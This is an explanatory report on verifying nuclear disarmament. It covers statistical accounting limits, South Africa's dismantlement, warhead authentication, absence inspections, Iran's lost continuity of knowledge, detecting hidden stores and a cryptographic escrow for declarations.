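chance of escaping = Φ((2 − h) / 1.02)

Here Φ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, the share of results below a given number of standard deviations from the average, and no longer for neutrons. If the state hides 0.4 tonnes, the limit is 1.6/1.02 = 1.57 standard deviations above the average, and 94 per cent of estimates fall below it. If the state hides 2 tonnes, the limit equals the average, and half of the estimates fall below it.

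| Amount hidden (tonnes) | Chance of escaping statistical detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% |
| 0.4 | 94% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4 | 2.5% |

An honest state fails the test 2.5 per cent of the time. Hiding 0.4 tonnes, which is 50 significant quantities if the material is plutonium, raises that risk only to 6 per cent. A state can hide an amount equal to about a fifth of the uncertainty and be confident of escaping detection, or an amount equal to all of it if it accepts a 50 per cent chance of detection.

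Even if the declaration matches the inspectors' estimate exactly, they can't rule out a hidden stock of 1 or 2 tonnes, because their estimate might be too low by that much. A cheat can count on hiding only a much smaller amount.

The example also assumes that the estimate has no systematic bias. If a flaw in the method made the estimate 1 tonne too low on average, the state could hide 1.4 tonnes with the same 94 per cent chance of escaping detection. But the calculation covers only statistics, and an informant or a forged logbook could expose a stock that the totals would never reveal.

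The National Academies applied this reasoning to real arsenals in 2005. They assumed that even a thorough examination would leave uncertainties of at least 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium, and took a fifth of the result. They also allowed for experienced states making more than one weapon from a significant quantity.

| State | Uncertainty in 2005 (significant quantities) | What it could confidently hide (weapons) |
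|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000 | Several hundred |
| United States | 1,400 | Several hundred |
| France | 60 | One or two dozen |
| United Kingdom | 50 | One or two dozen |
| China | 40 | One or two dozen |
| Pakistan | 2 | At most one or two |
| Israel | 1 | At most one or two |
| India | 1 | At most one or two |
| North Korea | Less than 1 | No estimate given |

The entry for North Korea is the most out of date. Göttsche took a rough later estimate of the country's stocks, 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of highly enriched uranium, and assumed errors of up to 10 per cent for plutonium and 20 per cent for uranium. That leaves up to 3.5 kg of plutonium and 150 kg of uranium in doubt. At 5 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium per warhead, this is enough for about seven warheads (0.7 + 6).

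The 2005 percentages now look optimistic about what outsiders know of the large arsenals. The estimates that Wood and colleagues collected in 2014 had uncertainties of about 6 per cent for Russian plutonium, 16 per cent for Russian enriched uranium and around 30 per cent for French weapons plutonium. Better access could narrow these ranges, but according to Göttsche, only the United States and Britain had published figures for their military stocks together with some of their production history.

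### South Africa

South Africa gave inspectors the access that this kind of accounting needs. Between 1979 and 1989 it completed six simple gun-type nuclear weapons, which fire one piece of enriched uranium into another. All the uranium came from a single pilot plant near Pretoria. The government decided to end the programme in November 1989, and President de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled the following February. By 6 September 1991 workers had melted down the last of the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. The safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later, and inspections began in November, so no inspector ever saw an intact weapon.

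A state can account for its uranium and still conceal that it once built bombs, as South Africa did at first. Its initial declaration listed the nuclear material but not what the material had been for. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete, although the uranium-235 balances at both of the country's enrichment plants showed discrepancies. *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Heinonen, 2014) notes that this report gave no hint of a weapons programme. De Klerk revealed the programme on 24 March 1993, one day after officials had finished destroying its technical documents.

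The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes how inspectors tried to establish, after the announcement, that South Africa had built only six weapons. They compared the Atomic Energy Corporation's records of the uranium it had supplied with the weapon builders' dismantling records, and concluded that all the uranium had been returned. They matched serial numbers on surviving parts against the logbooks for each weapon. They also visited the sites they asked to see and interviewed staff. But nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because the engineers regarded it as ordinary metal.

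These checks tested the account of the declared uranium. To find out whether there had also been undeclared uranium, the inspectors went through thousands of the pilot plant's operating records, recalculated its output day by day, and studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process.

The weak point was the tails. The operators had measured their enriched uranium carefully but paid little attention to the waste, about 370,643 kg of it in some 600 cylinders. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, used South African figures to show how much this mattered. The tails contained 0.456 per cent uranium-235 on average, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. In kilograms, that error is:

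370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

Two standard errors, the usual 95 per cent range, come to 526 kg. Any uranium-235 not in the tails had to be in the product, so the estimate of weapons material was uncertain by the same amount.

South African officials said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of that, or under 105 kg, and that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. Cochran estimated that the missing material was enough for about two more weapons of the South African type. The discrepancy was statistically insignificant, but a real theft of that size would have been too. By the National Academies' rule, a cheat could expect to hide an amount equal to a fifth of the uncertainty. Cochran wrote that only South Africa knew which explanation was true, and urged the IAEA to measure the tails again.

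Some measurements settled much of the argument. According to the National Academies, samples from the cylinders contained substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts had recorded, as the inspectors had calculated from the original logs. By September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration. The National Academies put the remaining uncertainty at under 25 kg.

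That amount is less than one significant quantity and perhaps half of what a South African gun-type weapon needed, though Cochran calculated that a more advanced design could have used as little as 12.5 kg. The National Academies also describe the amount in question as roughly 5 per cent of the declared stock, which implies a stock of about 500 kg. That total is hard to check because South Africa has kept it secret, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) cites expert estimates of about 800 kg.

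The phrase "no evidence" meant more in 1993 than a year earlier because inspectors had since run tests that would probably have revealed a large hidden stock. Göttsche adds that measuring all the waste took several more years, after which inspectors declared the enriched uranium fully accounted for. According to Heinonen, the IAEA's statement for 2010, nineteen years after inspections began, was the first to list South Africa among the countries where all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

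### Why a larger programme would be harder

South Africa made weapons-grade uranium at one plant for little more than a decade. In a larger programme, the same percentage error amounts to far more material. Wood and colleagues give the US stock of highly enriched uranium as about 740 tonnes, so a five per cent error would be about 37 tonnes, well over 1,000 significant quantities.

Older programmes also have worse records. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2000) concluded that no nuclear-armed state could ever account for all its material with complete accuracy, because some early records were poor and others no longer existed. South Africa was able to hand over thousands of pages of records, but inspectors in Iraq had to work around missing records.

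South Africa had also removed all the uranium from its weapons, so inspectors could measure it directly. A state that keeps some of its arsenal would have material inside warheads whose contents are secret. The National Academies give the example of a state with 500 kg of plutonium that declares 100 weapons containing 5 kg each. If the weapons contain only 4 kg each, 100 kg is left over, enough for 25 undeclared weapons, even though the plutonium total is correct and the 100 declared weapons exist.

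Dismantling some of the weapons helps inspectors estimate how much material the rest contain. If the state takes apart 50 weapons of the same type and hands over 250 kg of plutonium, inspectors have good reason to think the other 50 contain the remaining 250 kg.

The errors in a state's production history do not shrink as it cuts its arsenal. While a state has thousands of weapons, uncertainty about material for a few hundred more may not matter much. Göttsche imagines a state that has cut its arsenal to 300 weapons and has enough material left over for another 1,000, give or take 300. The margin of error would then be as large as the declared arsenal.

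## How do inspectors confirm that weapons have left and stayed away?

Production records can't show whether the 150 weapons that inspectors watched leave were real, or whether any have since come back. Inspectors could follow each weapon until workers take it apart, or they could check only that the place the weapons came from is empty. Following the weapons would give stronger evidence. But as Podvig and colleagues note, governments have so far dismantled their warheads under strict national control, so most of the experience comes from inspecting missiles and launchers.

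### Following a weapon to its destruction

To follow weapons, inspectors need a list of them. *Nuclear Weapons*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2005 study, describes how detailed that list might be. The simplest list gives one total for the whole arsenal, and a fuller one splits the total by type and status. For inspections to begin, the state must also declare how many weapons are at each site. Inspectors can follow individual weapons only if they have the serial number and location of each one.

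Governments have struggled to agree even to share their totals. In 1995 the United States proposed that it and Russia confidentially exchange their total numbers of weapons and the number each had dismantled every year since 1980. Russia declined to discuss the draft and showed no interest in another in 2000. At the time of the National Academies report, official American estimates of the Russian stockpile could be wrong by as many as 5,000 weapons in either direction.

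With a full list, inspectors could attach a tag to each weapon's container. One design is a patch of clear resin full of tiny reflective crystals. Inspectors photograph it under lights from several angles, and a forger would have to copy the position and tilt of the crystals to reproduce the pattern of glints. Inspectors would also put a seal across the lid, which would show whether someone had opened the container but wouldn't keep anyone out. In a fibre-optic seal, for example, light travels around a loop of cable, and cutting the loop disturbs the light.

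A tag identifies only the container, so inspectors must establish what is inside before they seal it. A nuclear state won't let foreigners watch its workers dismantle a warhead, so inspectors could instead search the room beforehand, guard the exits during the work, and measure the containers of plutonium or uranium that come out.

### Telling a warhead from a decoy

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons that instruments can detect from outside a container. An attribute test uses this radiation to check for a few properties that every weapon of a given kind should have. Inspectors might check whether the object contains plutonium, whether the mass exceeds an agreed threshold, and whether there is less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, as in weapons-grade material. A decoy containing enough plutonium of the right grade would pass. A state with tonnes of spare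 plutonium could make some of these decoys, although each would use up several kilograms.

Inspectors can compare the radiation from each item with a template, which is the radiation pattern of a warhead they already accept as genuine. This test is harder to fool because a decoy has to imitate the whole pattern. But if the reference warhead is a fake, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing the reference themselves from a missile on duty, since a state is unlikely to arm its working missiles with dummies. They would then have to keep that warhead under seal until they measured it.

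Both tests collect data that could reveal the weapon's design, so they need an information barrier, in practice a box with a computer that shows inspectors only a green or red light. The host worries that the box might secretly store or transmit the data, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. The host could supply several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one to use and others to take apart. But the host will want to keep any box that has measured a warhead, so the inspectors can't take apart the one they used.

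A zero-knowledge measurement is designed so that the detectors never record the weapon's secret design. In a version the physicists Glaser and Goldston and the computer scientist Barak proposed in 2014, a machine fires neutrons through the object at a bank of detectors. The number reaching each detector depends on the design. Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring a genuine warhead's reading up to an agreed total.

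Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 counts and a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a particular detector. The host preloads that detector with 700 counts, and a genuine warhead brings it to 1,000. Every other detector also ends at 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about the design from the readings. If a decoy lets 500 neutrons through, the first detector ends at 1,200.

The host might try to hide the decoy by preloading 500 instead. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, one for the item under test and one for the reference warhead, and the inspector chooses which set to use on which object. If the host has adjusted one set to suit the decoy, there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspector will use it on the reference warhead, where it will read 500 + 300 = 800. Over five tests with newly prepared detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to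 1 in 32.

Random variation could still leak information. Neutron counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so a count averaging 1,000 varies by about 32. If the host preloaded exactly 700 every time, only the warhead's 300 would vary, and the inspector could work out the 300 from the spread of repeated readings. The host therefore lets the preloaded counts vary in the same random way, so that the total has the same spread whatever the warhead contributed. Researchers have tested the method on metal cubes. Like any template test, it only works if the reference warhead is genuine.

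### Counting missiles and inferring warheads

Past agreements mostly avoided these problems by dealing with missiles, launchers and bombers, which are larger and less secret than warheads. After the Cuban crisis of 1962, the United Nations was supposed to confirm on the ground that the Soviet missiles had gone, but the plan did not cover warheads, and Cuba refused the inspections. The Americans, watching from outside, missed the short-range weapons that stayed behind and, according to Podvig and colleagues, did not notice when those weapons left either. The United States withdrew its missiles from Turkey by the end of April 1963, under a secret part of the deal that included no verification.

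The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 brought far more thorough inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, monitored the gates of missile plants, observed the destruction and returned to check the closed bases. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. But they could remove the nuclear device from each missile first, so destroying a missile did not necessarily destroy its warhead.

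Missile counts can also make an arsenal look larger than it is. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. By November 1996 all the warheads from intercontinental missiles in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had gone to Russia. Under START's rules they still counted as deployed in those countries, because removing the missiles from their silos took considerably longer. START data did not show all three countries free of deployed strategic weapons until January 2002.

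### Checking that a place is empty

New START came closer to counting real warheads. Each side told the other how many were on its missiles at each base, and could make up to ten inspections a year at missile, submarine and bomber bases. An inspection went as follows:

1. The inspecting side named a base at short notice.
2. Within an hour, the host had to stop missiles from leaving, along with any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one. It could not open closed silos or move submarines out of the base's waters.
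3. The host reported how many warheads were on each launcher at the base.
4. The inspectors chose one launcher and counted the warheads on its missile.

If the host said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, inspectors could test it by placing a neutron detector between 7 cm and 2 m away. They first measured the natural background and calculated a threshold:

threshold = average background + 4 × √(average background)

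If the background averages 100 counts, the threshold is 140, about four standard deviations higher, so an ordinary object would exceed it by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

Podvig and colleagues propose using these procedures to show that a base has no nuclear weapons. Inspectors would check missiles in their launchers as they did under New START, expecting to count zero warheads. They would also enter the storage bunkers, which New START did not cover, look for objects large enough to hold a warhead, and test any they found for radiation.

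This approach protects warhead designs because an honest host never has to let inspectors measure a warhead. Inspectors could therefore use more intrusive instruments, including beams of neutrons or gamma rays, without an information barrier. The host also has no reason to present a fake warhead, since it would only make the base look armed. Hosts might still want to cover other sensitive equipment or limit where inspectors go.

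New START's neutron test works only on warheads that contain plutonium, because weapons made only with highly enriched uranium emit too few neutrons to detect. Inspectors would need the more intrusive instruments for those weapons, and shielding around an object may hinder even these. New START partly addressed the shielding problem by forbidding the host to put objects removed from an aircraft into containers.

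A host might also move its warheads out before the inspectors arrive. New START's restrictions were designed for missiles, and warheads are much smaller. A Soviet estimate from the 1980s put one American submarine warhead at about 92 kg, light enough for an ordinary van. Podvig and colleagues suggest stopping all movement once inspectors reach the base, but admit that a state could still cheat. But it would have to do so before every inspection. If each attempt carried a 10 per cent risk of discovery, the risk of being caught at least once in ten inspections would be about 65 per cent.

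The study also calls for inspectors to look for the equipment and people that nuclear weapons need, such as hardened doors, alarms, climate control and specially trained units. Without these, a base would struggle to keep weapons safely for long. The study argues that a secret store elsewhere would need the same support, and that someone would probably discover it eventually. This argument is reasonable for permanent storage but weaker for a stay of weeks. The Soviet weapons in Cuba went unnoticed for that long, although there were no inspectors on the island.

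Inspectors can check aircraft as well as buildings. When the United States converted its B-1B bombers, workers welded a metal sleeve into one of the attachment points for each cruise-missile pylon and removed the cable connectors that carried the arming signal to nuclear weapons in the bomb bays. Under New START, Russia had 30 days to inspect a converted bomber. It complained that some American conversions could be undone. Ukraine had a similar arrangement for Russian aircraft based in Crimea. In June 2009, officials from both countries certified that an inspection of 17 Su-24 bombers had found nothing that would let the aircraft use nuclear weapons.

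The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The two governments now have only national technical means and whatever each chooses to disclose. The absence proposal therefore builds on procedures that worked for years but are no longer in use.

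### Where did the weapons go?

Even a perfect absence inspection would show only that a place is empty on the day of the visit. If inspectors find 150 empty storage vaults, the weapons could have been dismantled or moved to a central depot or an undeclared bunker. Belarus had this problem after Russia took back the Soviet weapons stationed there. It knew the weapons had left, but complained that it had little information about where they were or how Russia was destroying them.

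Podvig and colleagues deliberately don't address what happens to weapons after they leave a base. They argue that disarmament would be easier if states first gathered their warheads in a few depots and let inspectors confirm that there were none elsewhere. But inspectors can only confirm absence in the places they are allowed to enter, so they can't rule out another depot they don't know about.

To know where a withdrawn weapon is, inspectors need continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that they maintain with seals, cameras and visits for as long as the weapon or its material exists. That record can end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the equipment.

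### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

Iran's case is relevant because inspectors had measured nearly all of its dangerous stock of enriched uranium and then lost track of it. Iran has never declared a withdrawal of nuclear weapons, however, and says its nuclear programme is peaceful.

According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. At 60 per cent enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium, so only 8 kg of the estimate relied on other information, such as operating records.

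On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that day that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By September the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge of all Iran's enriched uranium.

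The agency had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran stopped giving inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed the agency's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA says it will not be able to restore its record of the centrifuges, because nobody outside Iran knows how many the workshops made after inspectors lost access. It has not said this about the uranium. If Iran presented the material, inspectors could weigh it, measure its enrichment and compare the results with their last figures.

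For a few months inspectors seemed to be returning to Iran. Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 that set out procedures for inspecting all declared facilities and material. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites by November. On 20 November the board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

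Satellite images could only partly make up for the lack of access. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The images couldn't show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium. Stored as uranium hexafluoride, the 60 per cent material would weigh about 650 kg, so a small convoy could move it even in heavy containers. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran answered that they had come under illegal military attack.

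American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more. In June it reported that it could not give the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's November report, recounts that Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June. They agreed that a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched material, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

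The agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. When Grossi briefed the council on 27 October, he said remote monitoring had found no sign that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities, but added that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

Iran's main reason for refusing access is the threat of further attack. In a 3 November letter, it told the agency that Trump's public threats had undermined the legal, technical and security conditions needed for safe inspections. It also promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reported that Iran's ambassador in Vienna,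 Reza Najafi, said the attacks had caused the loss of continuity and accused the agency of blaming the victim.

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has gone further. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, a report in Arabic on Grossi's press conference of 18 November, quotes him as ruling out access until Iran's conditions are met and the war ends permanently. He also suggested that the agency wanted to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked.

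Grossi replied that Iran can't suspend its legal obligations and that inspections need not wait for a political settlement. The agency is willing to discuss Iran's safety and security concerns, and has proposed that inspectors return in gradual technical steps. Grossi also pointed out that Iran calls its programme peaceful while preventing inspectors from checking. Iran's fear is understandable, since an inspection report could help an attacker find material that survived the earlier strikes. But the same secrecy would hide a diversion of material, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it serves.

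As of 18 November 2026, Grossi still could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. Inspectors had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They had never visited a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced the day before the first attacks, and Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where it is. The agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon, but none of this proves that it has.

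If inspectors return, they may find it hard to account for all the uranium, because bombing could have buried or scattered some of it where nobody can measure it. If Iran presented nine tenths of its uranium enriched to 60 per cent and said that the attacks had destroyed the rest, the missing tenth would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to search the rubble for traces of it, and any uranium they could not find might equally be in an undeclared store.

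## How are stocks left out of a declaration found?

If a state has moved weapons or uranium to an undeclared store, inspectors have to find the store before they can measure anything in it. A gap in the production records may suggest that a hidden stock exists, but it doesn't show where the stock is. Inspectors can learn the location from satellites, environmental samples and people who know about the store, but all of these are better for finding a factory than a warehouse.

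### Why a store is harder to find than a factory

Purpose-built nuclear bunkers are easy to recognise in satellite photographs, so a cheating state would probably avoid them. The National Academies expected it to choose something like a warehouse in an industrial complex. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of warheads. Instruments can detect their neutrons and gamma rays only within about 100 metres, and shielding shortens that distance further. The weapons need new batteries and fresh tritium from time to time, but a small crew could replace both without attracting attention. The crew could also move the weapons in unescorted commercial vans.

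Making new material is usually much harder to hide. The National Academies estimated what a state would need to produce ten significant quantities a year:

| | Store of existing weapons | Reactor making plutonium | Centrifuge plant enriching uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A house, for hundreds of weapons | Large, with distinctive equipment | About 10,000 square metres |
| Energy | Little | About 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city | About 300 kilowatts of electricity, like a large commercial building |
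| Natural uranium | None | 40–80 tonnes a year | 40–80 tonnes a year |
| People | A few | Several hundred across the programme | Several hundred across the programme |

Infrared sensors on satellites can detect a reactor's heat even if a state disguises the building. A small centrifuge plant is much easier to disguise, although the state must still obtain uranium and convert it into a form the centrifuges can use. A state that already has a hidden stock of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can skip production and assemble weapons in almost any large building, if it accepts a higher risk of accidents and theft.

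According to the National Academies, American intelligence learned of every known foreign nuclear weapons programme well before the country had a nuclear device. But the known cases can't include a programme that nobody discovered, and most of the discoveries concerned reactors and enrichment plants. Analysts also got important details wrong. They identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the country's first nuclear test, but thought it would take three more years to start working. The National Academies concluded that a complete secret production programme would very probably be discovered, but that hidden weapons might go undetected for many years, perhaps decades.

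### Traces in air and dust

Nuclear plants release small amounts of material that inspectors can collect far away. Dissolving used reactor fuel to extract plutonium releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very difficult to trap. An IAEA expert group estimated in 1999 that a sampler could detect the gas from a small plant more than 100 km downwind in stable weather. The group also considered a million square kilometres of the Middle East and judged that 26 sampling stations would probably detect such a plant in the areas most suitable for building one.

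Radiation detectors with a range of 100 metres could not cover a million square kilometres. Each would cover a circle of about 0.03 square kilometres, so it would take some 32 million of them, even with no overlap.

Air sampling is much less effective at detecting centrifuge plants. The same expert group estimated that a plant making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even at the upper figure, 26 stations could cover only a tiny fraction of the region. A store of finished weapons does no processing, so it releases none of these gases or particles in normal use.

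Samples are most useful once inspectors can enter a suspect building. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with filter paper, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium. The proportions of isotopes can show whether the uranium was enriched, and sometimes when the material was purified. Particles can also remain after the material has gone, as seems to have happened at Turquzabad, near Tehran.

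Inspectors went to Turquzabad in 2019 and to two other undeclared Iranian sites in 2020 (IAEA, 2025). The agency concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 (The Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025), so inspectors arrived the year after the store was emptied. Nobody outside Iran knows where the contents are now, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report*, 2025).

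Iran disputes what the particles mean. In a reply that the IAEA circulated to its members, Iran said its security services had found further clues that sabotage or another malicious act had contaminated the sites. The agency has not accepted Iran's explanations as technically credible, according to a summary of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A swab can show that uranium was in a room, but inspectors need other evidence to determine who put it there and where the rest went.

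### People who know the secret

The National Academies considered a leak the surest way to find a hidden store. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, made public what he knew of Israel's undeclared weapons work. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret site at Natanz in August 2002. South Africa's bomb programme employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, though never more than 300 at once, and any of them could have revealed it.

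The number of people matters a great deal. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a small chance p of revealing it in any year, and that they decide independently. If n people keep the secret for t years:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

Suppose each person who knows about a hidden stock has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the secret in any given year. A production programme with 300 staff then has a 95 per cent chance of a leak within ten years. A store that ten people know about has a 10 per cent chance over the same period, and 26 per cent over thirty years. The real gap is probably wider, because a government that needs only ten people can choose the most loyal ones.

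Governments could try to raise p. Inspectors can ask for confidential interviews with people likely to know about undeclared work, as the IAEA has done. A treaty could also require every member to make it a crime to take part in banned activities, oblige citizens to report violations to an international body, and protect those who do. Supporters call this societal verification. But witnesses live under the government that is cheating, and a government willing to break a treaty may also ignore the law that protects them. Still, a government can never be certain that everyone involved will stay loyal, which may deter some governments from hiding weapons at all.

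An informant's report still has to be checked, and tags would help. If every declared weapon carries a tag, a single weapon without a valid one is direct evidence of a violation. Without tags, the state could claim that it had declared the weapon but had recently moved it and not yet updated the list.

### The right to inspect an undeclared place

Once satellite images or informants have identified a suspected site, inspectors have to visit it. Treaties differ in what they require before a challenge inspection can take place. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members of the executive council vote to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would require at least 30 of 51 council members to approve one. The IAEA can visit undeclared sites in countries that have accepted its Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens inspectors' rights,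 but it generally has to give 24 hours' notice and state its reasons for the visit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains strong provisions for challenge inspections. But no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention's inspections. Governments have instead relied on specially arranged missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested a challenge inspection of Syria in 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

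A team that did set out might be delayed by missing paperwork. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. These gaps are small, but a cheating state could use any of them to gain time.

A government that knows where a hidden store is may hesitate to say so, because the accusation could expose an informant. The National Academies thought commercial satellite images could often provide enough supporting evidence to avoid exposing the source. That is plausible for a reactor, but an image of an ordinary warehouse may show nothing unusual.

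They also expected other governments to treat a refusal as an admission of guilt if the evidence was serious. Iran's recent refusals show that refusal doesn't always imply guilt, since a state under attack has another reason to keep inspectors out. Even prompt access may come too late to find warheads. A state can't remove a reactor in 24 hours and would struggle to clean every particle from an enrichment plant, but it could empty a house full of warheads in one night. Satellites might see the vans, however. Inspectors do better when the host wants them there. In January 2026, they visited a Syrian military base holding undeclared items after the authorities supplied the information needed for a safe visit (OPCW, 2026).

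### Fixing the list without revealing it

A state may refuse to make a complete declaration because it would give an enemy a list of targets. North Korea has had particular reason to worry about this, since American proposals have asked it to disclose the locations of all its weapons and related facilities early. If talks then failed, the United States would still have the list.

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) proposed that North Korea write its whole declaration at the start and publish a cryptographic commitment to it. North Korea would then reveal the entries one at a time as negotiations progressed.

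The commitment is a string produced by a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone with the same document can repeat the calculation and get the same string. It is infeasible to recover the document from the string or to find a second document that produces the same string.

Hashing the whole declaration at once would force the state to reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues therefore divide the map into separate entries. They draw a rectangle around North Korea, 6 degrees of latitude by 7 degrees of longitude, and place a point at every minute, which is one sixtieth of a degree:

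(6 × 60) × (7 × 60) = 360 × 420 = 151,200 points

Neighbouring points are about 1.9 km apart from north to south and 1.4 km from east to west. The state writes an entry for every point, recording either a site or the absence of one. Only 100 to 200 of the entries would describe sites. Because the empty points have sealed entries too, outsiders can't tell from the seals which points have sites.

Each entry includes a secret random number. Without it, the United States could hash the words "no site here" for every point and see which seals matched. The entry also includes a random number that the inspecting side has just supplied, which proves that the state made the seal after receiving that number.

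The state then combines the seals in pairs, in a structure called a Merkle tree. With only four entries, and H for the hash function, the calculation is:

a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)

left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d)

published code = H(left, right)

Suppose inspectors ask about entry 4. The state gives them its text, along with c and left. They calculate d from the text, combine it with c to get right, and combine that with left. If the result equals the published code, they know the entry was in the original declaration. They learn nothing about the first three entries, because c and left are only hashes.

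The full tree works the same way with 18 levels, since 151,200 is between 2^17 and 2^18. To open one point, the state supplies that point's entry and 18 hashes, which take up 576 bytes if each hash is 256 bits long.

An entry can also have layers, so the state might first reveal that a point contains a storage site and only later, just before an inspection, how many warheads the site holds.

### What the escrow can expose

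Suppose American intelligence suspects that a warehouse near a town holds weapons. The United States names the nearest map point, and North Korea opens only that entry. If the entry describes a weapons store, North Korea had already declared the site, and the two sides can arrange to inspect it later. If the entry records no site, inspectors need to visit. Finding weapons there would prove that the declaration was false, because North Korea could no longer claim that it had been about to declare them.

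The state also has to write the list before it knows which sites foreign intelligence has found. In ordinary negotiations, it could wait for accusations and admit only to the places its opponents already knew about. With the escrow, it has to guess. Suppose it leaves out five sites, and each has a one-in-five chance of discovery. The chance that at least one comes to light is:

1 − 0.8^5 = 67 per cent

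If the state could put everything in one building with the same chance of discovery, the risk would fall to 20 per cent. Philippe and colleagues think the risk of exposure would give North Korea good reason to declare everything. That depends on how good the state thinks foreign intelligence is, and foreign intelligence may not be very good at finding a house-sized store.

Inspectors can't use the mathematics to work out where to look. If they opened 1,000 entries at random, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of picking the point with a single omitted site. Even if they picked it, they would see a valid entry recording nothing there, like more than 99 per cent of the others, and they would have to search the area to discover that it was false. The state also couldn't allow unlimited requests, because a government that could ask about all 151,200 points would soon have a list of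 targets.

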